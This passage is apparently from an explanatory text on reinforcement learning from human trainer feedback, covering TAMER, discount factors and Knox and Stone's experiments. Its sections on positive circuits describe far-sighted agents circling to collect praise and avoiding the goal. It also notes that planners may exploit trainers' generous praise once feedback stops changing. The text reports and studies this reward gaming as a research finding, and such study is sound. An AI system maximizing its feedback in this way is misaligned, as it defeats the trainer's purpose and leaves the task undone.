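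The dog's first step from the junction earns no reward on any route, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split between any two routes. The best return from the junction is 4. After one step along the long way, the best return left is 3, so that step has a regret of 1. Stepping into the flower bed has a regret of 3, and the first step along the short way has a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the short way to the long way about 73% of the time, and to the flower bed about 95% of the time.

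Knox and colleagues tested which model fitted real choices by recruiting people online and teaching them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game and hitting a sheep lost 50. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. The researchers designed the task so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best move was hard to work out from most positions. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

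They scored each model by its average *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made.

| Model | Loss | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (every choice 50:50) | 0.69 | – |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Regret fitted people's choices better than summed reward did, and its improvement over guessing was about 1.7 times as large. But neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% for the clip the person chose, and the summed-reward model's loss of 0.62 corresponds to about 54%.

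A second analysis isolated the part of regret that lies outside the clip. Knox and colleagues compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward and tested whether people still favoured the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The difference in summed reward cannot explain this result, because it did not vary across the pairs.

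With small sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model also produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did so, although the regret model usually performed slightly better.

This is the best evidence that people's judgements take account of what comes next, but it doesn't confirm TAMER's premise. The participants had practised the task and could compare two finished clips, whereas a TAMER trainer must judge one action almost at once. A simple rule, such as favouring the van that ends up closer to its destination, would also track $V^*$ fairly well with little forecasting.

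The task also did not involve chance, so the study cannot show whether people judge a decision by its expected result or by how it turned out. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. In the version of the regret model for tasks with chance events, buying the winning ticket still counts as a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the researchers ask.

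### A policy already in mind

Trainers may instead decide beforehand how the task should be done and check each action against that policy, which would also explain much of this evidence. Such a trainer would punish the dog's first step towards the flowers because it is the wrong way to go. The feedback would look far-sighted even if the trainer never thought about trampled flowers or an annoyed owner.

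Several successful algorithms need nothing more from a trainer. Policy Shaping, the method of Griffith and colleagues, only counts "right" and "wrong" labels and allows for a certain rate of error. SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, is the algorithm that Loftin and colleagues built on their finding that trainers use silence in different ways. It assumes that the trainer first decides whether an action matches the target policy, misjudging it with probability $\epsilon$. The trainer then stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ if the action seemed correct and $\mu^-$ if it seemed incorrect. The probability of silence after a correct action is therefore

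$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mu^+ + \epsilon\,\mu^-$$

Swapping $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ gives the probability of silence after an incorrect action. Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, and stays silent after 10% of those that seem correct and 80% of those that seem incorrect. The probability of silence is 13.5% after a correct action and 76.5% after an incorrect one. If the learner started with a 50% probability that the action was incorrect, silence would raise it to 85%, whereas TAMER would learn nothing from the silence.

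The learners that people taught successfully in Ho and colleagues' experiments work in a similar way. One started by assigning equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies for the grid, and each signal raised the probability of the policies that would explain it. None of these algorithms needs the trainer to put a value on an action's future effects.

Their success doesn't rule out forecasting, because a trainer who forecasts accurately will also label actions correctly. Nor does TAMER's success show that trainers look ahead. The regret study is also inconclusive. Regret measures departures from the best policy, so a person who noticed the van leaving the right route would tend to dislike the same clips as a person who worked out what the detour would cost.

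Both explanations can be true of the same trainer at different times. The people who trained Mountain Car agents first drove the car themselves until they had a strategy. They may have thought hard about consequences then and only applied the strategy during training. The agent benefits from that earlier foresight as long as the strategy is right and covers the situation. The difference matters when something unfamiliar happens, or when a designer wants the strength of a signal to reflect how bad an action's consequences are.

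### Telling the two apart

The two explanations make different predictions in some situations, which an experiment could set up.

| Situation | A trainer who forecasts results | A trainer who checks against a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong actions, one far more costly | Punishes the costly one more | Punishes both equally |
| An unexpected route that works just as well | Praises it | Punishes it |
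| The payoffs change and the trainer hears about it but cannot practise | Changes the feedback straight away | Keeps to the old feedback until a new policy is ready |
| A correct action by a learner that always botches the next step | May punish it | Praises it |

Some of these tests give stronger evidence of foresight than others. Graded feedback alone would not prove foresight, because a trainer could punish the flower bed more than the long way by following a rule that flowers matter more than time. The last situation reveals foresight only if the trainer forecasts what this particular learner will do, since a trainer who judges actions by $Q^*$ assumes perfect behaviour afterwards and would still praise the correct action. The change in payoffs is probably the most informative test, because the old policy is now wrong and the trainer has had no chance to learn a new one by habit.

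The delivery study comes closest to such a test. Its participants knew the payoffs, had no prescribed route and faced many positions in which the best move was hard to find, so they were less likely to have a complete policy in mind already. To separate the explanations, researchers would also need to compare regret with a model that counts wrong moves but ignores how serious they are. The most useful clips for this comparison would have equal numbers of mistakes but very different consequences.

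In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, people judged the same action by a virtual dog whose habits were varied. This tests whether trainers apply a fixed standard, but not whether they consider what will follow the action.

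## Why did short-sighted learning from trainers succeed where far-sighted learning failed?

Agents that considered only the next signal learned well from human trainers, whether or not the trainers themselves looked ahead. Knox and Stone noticed that every earlier project of this kind had made its agent more short-sighted than is usual in reinforcement learning, and that nobody had pointed this out. Researchers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward, but with human trainers they had used 0.7 for the chat-room agent Cobot, 0.75 for the kitchen robot Sophie, 0.75 or 0.9 in three other robot projects, and 0 for TAMER. Three of the publications didn't give the figure, so Knox and Stone got it from the researchers by email.

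Seemingly small differences in the discount factor greatly change how much future feedback counts. Feedback ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.99, 35% at 0.9 and only 3% at 0.7.

The prosthetic arm project fits the pattern despite its discount factor of 0.99, because its controller was short-sighted when measured in seconds. Each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second away was 200 steps away and counted for $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of its full value. In a grid world with steps of 0.8 seconds, the same discount factor would leave feedback a minute away with nearly half its value.

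None of this shows that short-sightedness helped, since the earlier projects had not compared discount factors. Knox and Stone made the first comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They predicted that a discount factor of 0 would generally work best in episodic tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. They based this prediction more on how much trainers praise than on trainers' foresight.

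### Positive circuits

Trainers tend to give more praise than punishment, even to agents that are doing badly. In the kitchen study, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards during the first quarter of the session, when the robot was usually at its worst. Across all sessions, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Positive feedback outweighed negative for 45 of them and equalled it for the other. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

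This generosity becomes a problem when the agent adds up future feedback and the task ends at a goal. With so much praise, at least one loop in the task is likely to be a positive circuit like those in the dog-training experiments. The agent can then collect more feedback by repeating that loop, whereas reaching the goal ends the feedback. Knox and Stone describe an agent that reaches the goal as "exiting a world rich with positive reward".

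At $\gamma = 1$, the feedback from endless circling has no upper limit, so no finite reward at the goal can compete with it. With a discount factor below 1, the total is finite but can still be very large. If each step of the loop earns an average of 0.5, the value of circling for ever is about

$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

which comes to 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

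Suppose a robot stands one step from its goal. It can enter the goal, which ends the episode, or turn back and follow a loop that earns 0.5 at every step. It will enter only if the feedback for that last step is worth more than the loop. The table shows how many times the trainer would have to press a key worth +1 to make it enter.

| Discount factor | Value of circling for ever | Presses needed for the last step |
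|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 51 |
| 1 | No limit | No number is enough |

A trainer could plausibly press twice when the robot arrives, but not 51 times. The calculation also explains why the robot's behaviour may baffle the trainer, since the robot might follow the praised route almost to the end and then turn round at the door.

Trainers can create positive circuits even when their feedback isn't positive on average. In the experiment in which people judged every possible move of a virtual dog, Ho and colleagues found that the average feedback was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, so rewards and punishments almost balanced. Yet a dog that maximized total feedback at $\gamma = 0.99$ would have gone round in circles under 38 of the 39 people's feedback. A dog can choose its moves, so it can avoid most of the punished ones and keep repeating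 a loop whose total feedback is positive. We can't tell from the average over all moves whether such a loop exists.

Designers of programmed rewards had already met this problem. An agent learning to ride a bicycle, for example, received bonuses for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop to collect them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that don't follow a particular form. To build a bonus of the right form, the designer gives each state a number called its potential, $\Phi$. As Wiewiora (2003) sets out, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

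$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential works like height on a hill. At $\gamma = 1$, the agent gets a bonus for climbing and an equal penalty for coming back down, so the two cancel out around any loop. A dog owner could follow this rule by giving +1 for each tile the dog moves towards the house and −1 for each tile it moves away. Many people in Ho and colleagues' experiment instead praised the dog for walking along the path in either direction.

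Trainers could also avoid positive circuits by giving only negative feedback, since the agent would then reach the goal as quickly as possible to escape further punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this remedy because it works only if every possible ending is good. If the task can also end in failure, such as a car crash on the way to a destination, the agent may learn to crash because that ends the punishment sooner.

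### When a constant changes the choice

The circuits are an extreme case of a more general difference between comparing signals and adding them up. Suppose a trainer's feedback on action $a$ in state $s$ is $f(s,a)$, and a more generous trainer adds a bonus $b(s)$ to the feedback on every action in that state. A myopic agent chooses the same action for both trainers:

$$\arg\max_a\,[f(s,a) + b(s)] = \arg\max_a f(s,a)$$

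The bonus raises all the options in a state equally, so it can't change which one is highest, even if the bonus differs from state to state. The trainer of a myopic agent therefore doesn't need a fixed zero point or the same standard in every state.

An agent that sums feedback does not have this protection. If the trainer adds the same bonus $b$ at every step of an episode that lasts $T$ steps, the return rises by

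$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

or by $bT$ when $\gamma = 1$. The increase depends on how long the episode lasts, and the agent's choices affect that. A positive bonus favours long routes and a negative one favours short routes, whatever the trainer wants. In a task that never ends, the same bonus adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy and so changes nothing.

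The example of the dog at the junction shows how this affects a trainer with perfect foresight. The route through the flower bed takes two steps and is worth 1, the long way takes six steps and is worth 3, and the short way takes four steps and is worth 4. At every step, the trainer could signal the optimal action value, $Q^*$, or the optimal advantage, $A^*$, which is 0 after the first step because the dog has no choices left. The trainer could also add 1 to each advantage, so that the best action earns a "good" instead of silence. The table gives the total feedback for each route at $\gamma = 1$.

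| Signal at every step | Flower bed | Long way | Short way | Choice of a dog that sums | Choice of a myopic dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | 2 | 18 | 16 | Long way | Short way |
| $A^*$ | −3 | −1 | 0 | Short way | Short way |
| $A^* + 1$ | −1 | 5 | 4 | Long way | Short way |

The myopic dog chooses correctly in every row because it compares only the signals at the junction. The dog that sums the signals goes wrong in the first row because it counts the same future reward at every step. It goes wrong in the last row because the long way collects six bonuses and the short way only four. Language models trained on summed step rewards can also count the same future reward repeatedly if each step's reward already includes a forecast of it.

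Any bonus above 0.5 per step makes the summing dog take the long way. If a harsh trainer instead subtracts more than 1.5 from every signal, the dog will trample the flowers because that walk ends soonest. In all these cases, the trainer knows exactly where each route leads and ranks the first steps correctly.

Exact $A^*$ scores are safe to sum because they are never positive. No loop can total more than zero, so there are no positive circuits. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose the highest reward available in every state is 0. An agent can never do better than a return of 0, and it can achieve that by taking a zero-reward action at every step. The best value of every state is therefore 0, and the value of an action is

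$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = r(s,a)$$

The discount factor multiplies zero, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Far-sighted and myopic agents would choose the same actions, but the far-sighted agent would use computation on unnecessary planning.

Potential-based shaping leads to the same result. If a designer uses the optimal value of each state, $V^*$, as the potential, adding the shaping bonus to the task's own reward gives $A^*$. The agent can then choose its next action from this reward alone.

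The result is fragile, however, because a learned estimate of $A^*$ is rarely exact. Knox and colleagues show that summing the estimates can lead to different behaviour from greedy choice once the highest estimate in some state is not 0, and that the harm depends on how much reward the agent collects around loops in the task. If the estimate for every good action around a loop is only 0.05 too high, the loop is worth 5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The same error, applied to all the actions in a state, would not affect a myopic agent.

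What feedback means therefore affects how the agent should use it. If feedback expresses a full judgement of each action, the agent can safely compare actions by their feedback, but it can safely sum feedback over time only if the best action in each state scores exactly zero. Human trainers are unlikely to meet that condition because they like to press "good" when an agent does well.

### Old feedback at new discount factors

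For their first experiment, Knox and Stone took recordings of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car and built a model of each trainer's feedback from the first 20 attempts in one session. Each model then served as the reward function for a new agent. Because the models stayed fixed, Knox and Stone could change only the discount factor.

Knox and Stone tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The agents learned with a version of Sarsa(λ) that could also search up to three steps ahead. Each agent had 4,000 attempts to drive the car out of the valley, with a limit of 400 steps per attempt, and Knox and Stone measured performance over the last 500 attempts.

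At $\gamma = 1$, the agents trained on each of the 19 models got the worst possible score, using all 400 steps without reaching the top. At 0.99, the agents trained on 18 of the 19 did too. On average, performance fell as the discount factor rose.

The far-sighted agents did collect praise. For all 19 trainers, the agent with a discount factor of 1 earned more predicted feedback per attempt than the agent with a discount factor of 0. All five of the $\gamma = 1$ agents that Knox and Stone watched kept driving through roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out.

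The course of learning supports the same conclusion. At $\gamma = 1$, the agents performed well at first, for a period that varied from trainer to trainer, and then quickly dropped to the worst possible score. They seem to have found the way out of the valley and later discovered that staying inside brought more reward. If they had simply been slow to learn a difficult task, they should have started badly and improved.

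This is strong evidence that summing was the cause, because the feedback was identical at every discount factor. The results at discount factors of 0 and 1 also don't depend much on the learning algorithm. At 0, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest predicted feedback, and at 1, endless circling is the best policy if any circuit has positive total feedback. The results between 0 and 1 are less certain, since Knox and Stone note that another algorithm might have collected more feedback.

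A different weakness of the experiment is that all 19 people had been training a myopic agent. Knox and Stone strongly suspected that trainers adapt to the algorithm they are teaching. A person whose agent responds only to immediate feedback may learn to reward each good push as it happens. Someone teaching a far-sighted agent might have noticed it circling and changed their approach. The far-sighted agents learned from stored feedback, which could not change, so the test may have been unfairly hard on them.

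### Forty-two live trainers

In the second experiment, people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested, so the trainers could adapt to it. Knox and Stone recruited the trainers online and randomly assigned them to discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they excluded people who had made errors or given almost no feedback, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers.

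The task was to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps. The trainers first steered the robot to the water themselves three times, then had a practice session. The researchers told them to use reward and punishment to teach the robot to reach the water as fast as possible, but let them choose their own strategy. The main session stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

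The agents used an algorithm called VI-TAMER. One part was TAMER's usual method of learning to predict the trainer's feedback. The other part was value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each state $s$ from the values of the states the agent can reach next:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $\hat H$ is the predicted feedback and $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The agent knew the map and updated the whole grid about 40 times during each step, so when the trainer's feedback changed, it could find nearly the best policy for the new feedback within a few steps. If a far-sighted agent failed, the likely cause was therefore its objective rather than poor planning.

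Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone compared the number of agents that reached the water all five times and found significant differences between discount factors of 0 and 1 ($p = 0.0006$) and between 0 and 0.9 ($p = 0.0325$). Given the group sizes, only one set of counts fits the reported probabilities: 10 of 10 agents succeeded at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, and 1 of 7 at 1.

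The difference between discount factors of 0 and 0.7 was not significant ($p = 0.4444$). The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents should discount trainers' feedback heavily, but it doesn't show that they must ignore the future altogether. That fits the arithmetic of the circuit, since at 0.7 a couple of extra presses at the goal can outweigh a loop.

Trainers who gave a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback did worse. Within each group, Knox and Stone could set a threshold for this ratio that separated the agents that never reached the water, whose trainers were all above it, from those that reached it at least once, whose trainers were all below it. The threshold was lower at higher discount factors, so far-sighted agents needed a lower ratio to succeed.

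Agents that failed had higher ratios of praise to punishment than agents that succeeded. If trainers were only reacting to what they saw, successful agents would have the higher ratios, because people normally punish a failing agent more and praise a successful one. Positive circuits explain the difference. The evidence is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to be generous or strict. But together with the Mountain Car results, in which the agents that earned the most feedback performed worst, it makes a good case that praise contributed to the failures.

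Trainers adapted to far-sighted agents by giving a larger share of negative feedback. At a discount factor of 0, all ten trainers gave more positive than negative feedback. At 0.7, five of the eight did so, and at 0.99 and above, most gave more negative than positive feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The shift may also be partly due to the robots' worse behaviour, which gave trainers more to punish.

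Adapting rarely removed the circuits. After training, Knox and Stone checked each trainer's feedback model for circuits with a positive total and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Half of the trainers who had given mostly negative feedback had still created one. The seven models without a positive circuit came from trainers who had given less than 0.63 units of positive feedback per unit of negative feedback.

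None of those seven trainers was in the group with a discount factor of 0, so all ten myopic agents learned the task from feedback that contained a positive circuit. The feedback was good enough for choosing each step, but if those agents had maximized its total at $\gamma = 1$, they would have avoided the water.

### Foresight or generous praise?

There are two possible explanations for the success of myopic learning. TAMER's explanation is that the trainer has already considered the future, so the agent gains nothing by considering it again. The other is that trainers' praise creates loops that trap any agent that adds up future praise, which a myopic agent doesn't do. This second explanation doesn't require trainers to have considered the future.

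The second explanation of why far-sighted agents failed has better support. It predicted the circling that Knox and Stone saw, the higher feedback that accompanied worse performance, and the failure of agents with generous trainers. But trainers who judged future value could have produced much of the same evidence. A trainer who signals the full value of each action will give positive feedback nearly everywhere in a task that ends well, so the agent will gain reward from every loop through those states. We therefore can't tell from the circling whether a trainer's "good" meant "this leads to the water" or "that was the right way to go".

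The failures show that most of these trainers were giving neither rewards that an agent could safely add up nor exact optimal advantages. Optimal advantages are never positive, so they would have created no positive circuits. The trainers may have been giving optimal advantages plus a bonus, which a myopic agent could use equally well.

A myopic agent can't work backwards from a reward at the goal, so it could learn the route only because trainers gave feedback on the steps along the way and mostly rated better steps above worse ones. Generous praise cannot explain why the myopic agents succeeded.

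But that ranking need not have come from forecasting. Like the Mountain Car trainers, the grid-world trainers had already done the task themselves, so they could have compared each step with a route they already knew.

Success at a discount factor of 0 doesn't show whether the agent should treat feedback as reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* points out that a reward-maximizing agent differs from one that treats feedback as a comment on its action only if the reward-maximizing agent values future feedback. At $\gamma = 0$, both choose the same action. The evidence against treating feedback as ordinary reward comes from the agents with high discount factors, which acted as reward-maximizing agents should and failed the task.

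The two explanations mostly account for different results. Correctly ranked steps explain why myopic agents could learn, and positive circuits explain why far-sighted agents could not. Neither experiment varied how far ahead the trainers could see, so it remains unclear where the correct ranking came from. A direct test would let half the trainers see only as far as the next cell. If myopic agents then learned much less from those trainers, foresight would be part of the reason trainers ranked steps correctly.

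Knox and Stone also warned that other instructions, algorithms or numerical values for the keys might produce different results. They thought a discount factor of 0 would probably prove best in most episodic tasks, but said that more analysis was needed to conclude this. If it did, they added, researchers might need to stop calling the signal "human reward", to avoid confusing it with the reward of standard reinforcement learning.

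Both experiments also gave far-sighted agents a reason to avoid the goal, because they could earn no more praise after reaching it. They may therefore have failed because of how the task ended, not because they are generally unable to plan with a trainer's feedback. In a continuing task, an agent can keep earning praise after it reaches the goal.

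## Can an agent plan ahead with a trainer's feedback?

The far-sighted agents in Knox and Stone's grid world planned well, but they received no more praise after reaching the goal. Knox and Stone therefore kept the planner and changed what happened when an agent reached the goal.

### Planning over predicted feedback

The planner, VI-TAMER, uses value iteration to compute each cell's value, which is how much predicted feedback the agent could collect starting from there. To choose a move, the agent adds the feedback predicted for each action to the discounted value of the cell that action leads to, and takes the action with the highest sum.

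Suppose the model predicts +1 for the step into the water and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cell next to the water is worth 1, the cell before it 0.99, and the start, 18 steps further back, about 0.83. The agent can follow these rising values to the water. A TAMER agent with the same predictions would have a basis for choosing a step only in the cell next to the water.

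The agent can pass values back like this only because Knox and Stone gave it the map. The map also has to be small, because even with 30 cells and four actions, VI-TAMER makes 4,800 updates during each step.

Unlike the original TAMER agents, this agent learns from silence, which it records as feedback of 0. A trainer can therefore weaken a loop just by no longer praising it.

### Sending the agent back to the start

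In the episodic version of the task, the planner counts no feedback after the step into the water. In the continuing version, that step takes the robot back to the start, and the planner also counts the feedback predicted for the next attempt. Little changes for the trainer, who already saw the robot reappear at the start after each success in the episodic version. Knox and Stone describe the change as "tricking the agent" into experiencing the task as continuing.

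The change removes the penalty for finishing. In the earlier example, a robot one step from its goal could circle for ever at 0.5 per step, which is worth 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the trainer needed 51 presses to make it finish. If the goal instead leads back to the start, and the route from there also earns 0.5 per step, the start is worth 50 too. Entering the goal is then worth $0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$ plus the feedback on that step, so a single press makes it worth 50.5, more than circling.

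Positive circuits can still trap the agent, but only if they earn more reward per step than the route to the goal. If a circuit earns 0.6 per step and the 19-step route earns 0.5, a far-sighted agent will prefer the circuit. The trainer can fix this with three extra presses each time the robot reaches the water, which raise the route's average to about 0.66. In the episodic version, the same circuit would be worth 60, and no trainer would press enough times to match it.

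Knox and Stone repeated their grid-world experiment with this one change. They recruited 25 trainers for each of the five discount factors and had 107 left after the same exclusions. As before, an agent succeeded fully if it reached the water five times within 300 steps.

Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose. The rates were similar at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and highest at 0.99, where 19 of 23 agents succeeded. At a discount factor of 1, which designers normally avoid in continuing tasks, only 12 of 23 did. The difference between 0.99 and 1 was only marginally significant ($p = 0.0574$), and no other pair of discount factors differed significantly.

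In the continuing task, at discount factors up to 0.9, a higher ratio of praise to punishment was now associated with success instead of failure, as one would expect if trainers praise good behaviour. This supports the explanation that far-sighted agents had failed because finishing would have ended the praise.

Knox and Stone ran the two experiments at different times, so the trainers may have differed in skill. The myopic agents provide a rough check on this, because an agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores whatever follows the goal. Their success rate was lower in the second experiment, though not significantly ($p = 0.289$). Weaker trainers could not explain why far-sighted agents did so much better in the second experiment than in the first.

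According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time that people had consistently trained a far-sighted agent with live feedback.

### What far-sighted agents gained

Myopic agents succeeded about as often as far-sighted ones, so the success rates alone give no reason to prefer far-sighted learning. It may still have an advantage, because feedback can convey the goal as well as the steps. A trainer who gives +1 at the water and nothing elsewhere conveys only the goal, while one who gives +1 for every step along a chosen route and −1 for every other step conveys only the route. Participants described strategies that fitted the second pattern, so Knox and Stone couldn't assume that the agents had learned anything about the goal.

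They therefore tested the fully successful agents in two new situations, with no further training. In one test, they started each agent in turn from ten cells that were off the shortest route and gave it 100 steps each time to reach the water. Agents with higher discount factors succeeded more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the water from all ten cells.

Knox and Stone name a confound in this test. Agents with different discount factors may have visited these cells to different extents during training, so some may already have received feedback there. A planner can also pass without knowing that the water is the goal. If it has learned only that steps along the route earn praise, it will walk to the route from elsewhere and then follow it to the water, though it needs the map to do this.

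In the other, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked a cell on the shortest route, two cells below the water, and set the predicted feedback for moving into it to 0.

| Discount factor | Agents that found another way to the water |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Following the praised route was no longer enough, so this is better evidence that feedback can teach more than a list of steps. It still doesn't prove that the agents had learned the trainer's purpose. In a continuing task, reaching the water also returns the agent to the start of the praised route, so an agent could go there just to collect more praise. Ten of the 19 agents at 0.99 also failed to find a way round, although all of them had learned the original task.

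*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, concludes that far-sighted learning made TAMER more robust when the layout changed, but also let agents exploit trainers' generous praise. A trainer can often correct this during the lesson, but once the trainer leaves and the feedback model stops changing, nobody is likely to correct any new exploit the planner finds.

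### When the agent plans only nearby

VI-TAMER updates every cell equally often, which is impossible in tasks with very many states. Most practical algorithms spend more of their computation on states near the agent. To test how this affects learning from a trainer, Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER. It repeatedly simulates walks of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and updates only the actions on those walks. It chooses the walks with Upper Confidence Trees (UCT), a search method that balances promising actions against ones it has seldom tried.

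Both planners used a discount factor of 0.99 in the continuing task. VI-TAMER had 22 trainers and aVI-TAMER had 19. aVI-TAMER's local updates made learning much slower. Its median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer of its agents reached the water ten times within the session's 450 steps ($p = 0.0001$).

Knox and Stone suspect that praise caused this problem too. Every action starts with a value of 0, and because most feedback is positive, updates tend to raise the values of places the agent already knows. Unvisited places stay at 0 and look worse, so the agent returns to the places it knows and updates their values again. The trainer can't break this cycle by praising steps near the water, because the agent never goes there. Knox and Stone write that the agent needs to reach the goal to learn the predictions that might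 lead it there.

In maps of the learned values, many cells far from the agent's path still had their starting value, which supports this account. aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per step, a median of 589 compared with VI-TAMER's 4,800, but Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much. Four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of the search by less than one step, because the number of possible walks grows so fast with their length.

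The standard remedy is to start with high values, so that unvisited places look attractive. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, explain why this works poorly with a live trainer. The agent would explore almost everywhere, often against the trainer's feedback, and would seem unable to learn. The feedback model also keeps changing. Resetting the values to high ones after each change would erase what the agent had learned, but the effect of setting them high only once would wear off. Knox and Stone later suggested starting from an estimate of the average feedback instead, but did not test this.

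With local updates, making the task continuing no longer clearly helped. A third group of 18 trainers taught aVI-TAMER in the episodic task and had about the same overall success. Agents may have been more stable in the continuing task, where four of the 11 that had completed a perfect run later relapsed, compared with seven of nine in the episodic task ($p = 0.09$).

The Mountain Car recordings gave a more favourable result for continuing tasks. Knox and Stone reused the 19 feedback models from their earlier experiment, but sent the car back to a starting position whenever it escaped the valley. This improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. Performance was best at 0.7, although not significantly better than at 0, and was still poor above 0.9. However, the trainers had been teaching myopic agents when they gave the feedback.

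### Adding a way to fail

All the earlier grid-world tasks could end only in success, so in the episodic version a trainer could teach a far-sighted agent by punishing everything it did. Knox and Stone removed this option by adding a black pit closer to the start than the water. They compared both planners in both versions of the task, at a discount factor of 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each group.

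The earlier patterns mostly reappeared in weaker form. VI-TAMER did best in the continuing task, with a large advantage over VI-TAMER in the episodic task ($p < 0.0001$ for reaching the water ten times). Its advantage over aVI-TAMER in the continuing task was less certain, because it reached the water sooner ($p = 0.026$) but the difference in how many agents got there ten times was not significant ($p = 0.26$). Knox and Stone had expected the pit to make the continuing version more valuable for aVI-TAMER, but it did not. They suggest the pit may have helped by giving the agent an intermediate place to reach, where it could get feedback on nearby cells.

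In the episodic task, the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, did better than the stronger one, VI-TAMER ($p = 0.037$). Knox and Stone think aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits that kept VI-TAMER from the water. They write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". A better planner improves performance only if maximizing the predicted feedback also accomplishes the task.

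### Who does the work?

These experiments suggest that planning ahead reduces the trainer's work but increases the agent's. A myopic agent needs no model of the world and no planner, but the trainer has to micromanage it and teach it again when the best route changes. A far-sighted agent can fill in steps that the trainer never judged and may find a new route by itself. But it needs a model of the world, enough computation to plan through nearly all of it, and feedback that doesn't make repeating a loop more rewarding than reaching the goal.

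Knox and colleagues write that far-sighted algorithms are easier on the trainer "when they work" but harder to design. In 2013, they still considered TAMER better than the best far-sighted alternative at many complex tasks.

Knox and Stone recommended that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing, even if the task naturally ends. They advised myopic learning for practical applications, because large tasks make local updates hard to avoid. They recommended far-sighted learning for research and thought it would eventually contribute more.

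### Later planners

Later researchers have eased some of these limits by giving the agent more than key presses. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) addressed the local-update problem using UCT planning in a similar 30-cell grid. The trainer first steered the agent to the goal once, and the agent inferred an initial feedback model from that demonstration. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it learned the best route in three or four episodes, compared with five to eight without the demonstration.

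One of the researchers did all the training, however, and continued each time until the agent had learned the best route. Between 61% and 82% of this trainer's feedback was negative, depending on the method and discount factor, whereas two-thirds of the trainers in Knox and Stone's episodic experiment gave mostly praise. The study therefore shows that a demonstration can guide exploration, but it does not show that a demonstration protects a planner from the effects of mostly positive feedback.

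An agent can also get feedback on places it has never visited. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), an agent learned a model of the world from random exploration and used it to generate hypothetical behaviour, which a user labelled as good, unsafe or neutral. Some examples were chosen because the current reward model rated them highest, so the user could correct errors in the reward model before the agent exploited them. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner and was tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. It learned to avoid the trap, while agents that had labels only for real experience never completed the test.

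The users in those experiments were programs that labelled behaviour according to the true reward, so their labels were safe to add up, whereas human trainers' feedback often is not.

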